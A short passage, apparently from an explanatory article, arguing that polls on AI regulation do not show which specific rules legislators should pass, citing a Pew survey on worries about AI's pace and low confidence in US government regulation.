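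These polls also don't show which rule legislators should pass. The question did not mention a particular law, a price or a delayed medical treatment, and someone who wants "more regulation" might mean labels on chatbots or a ban on superintelligence. Many supporters may also doubt that regulation would work. In the Pew survey where 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate it, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.
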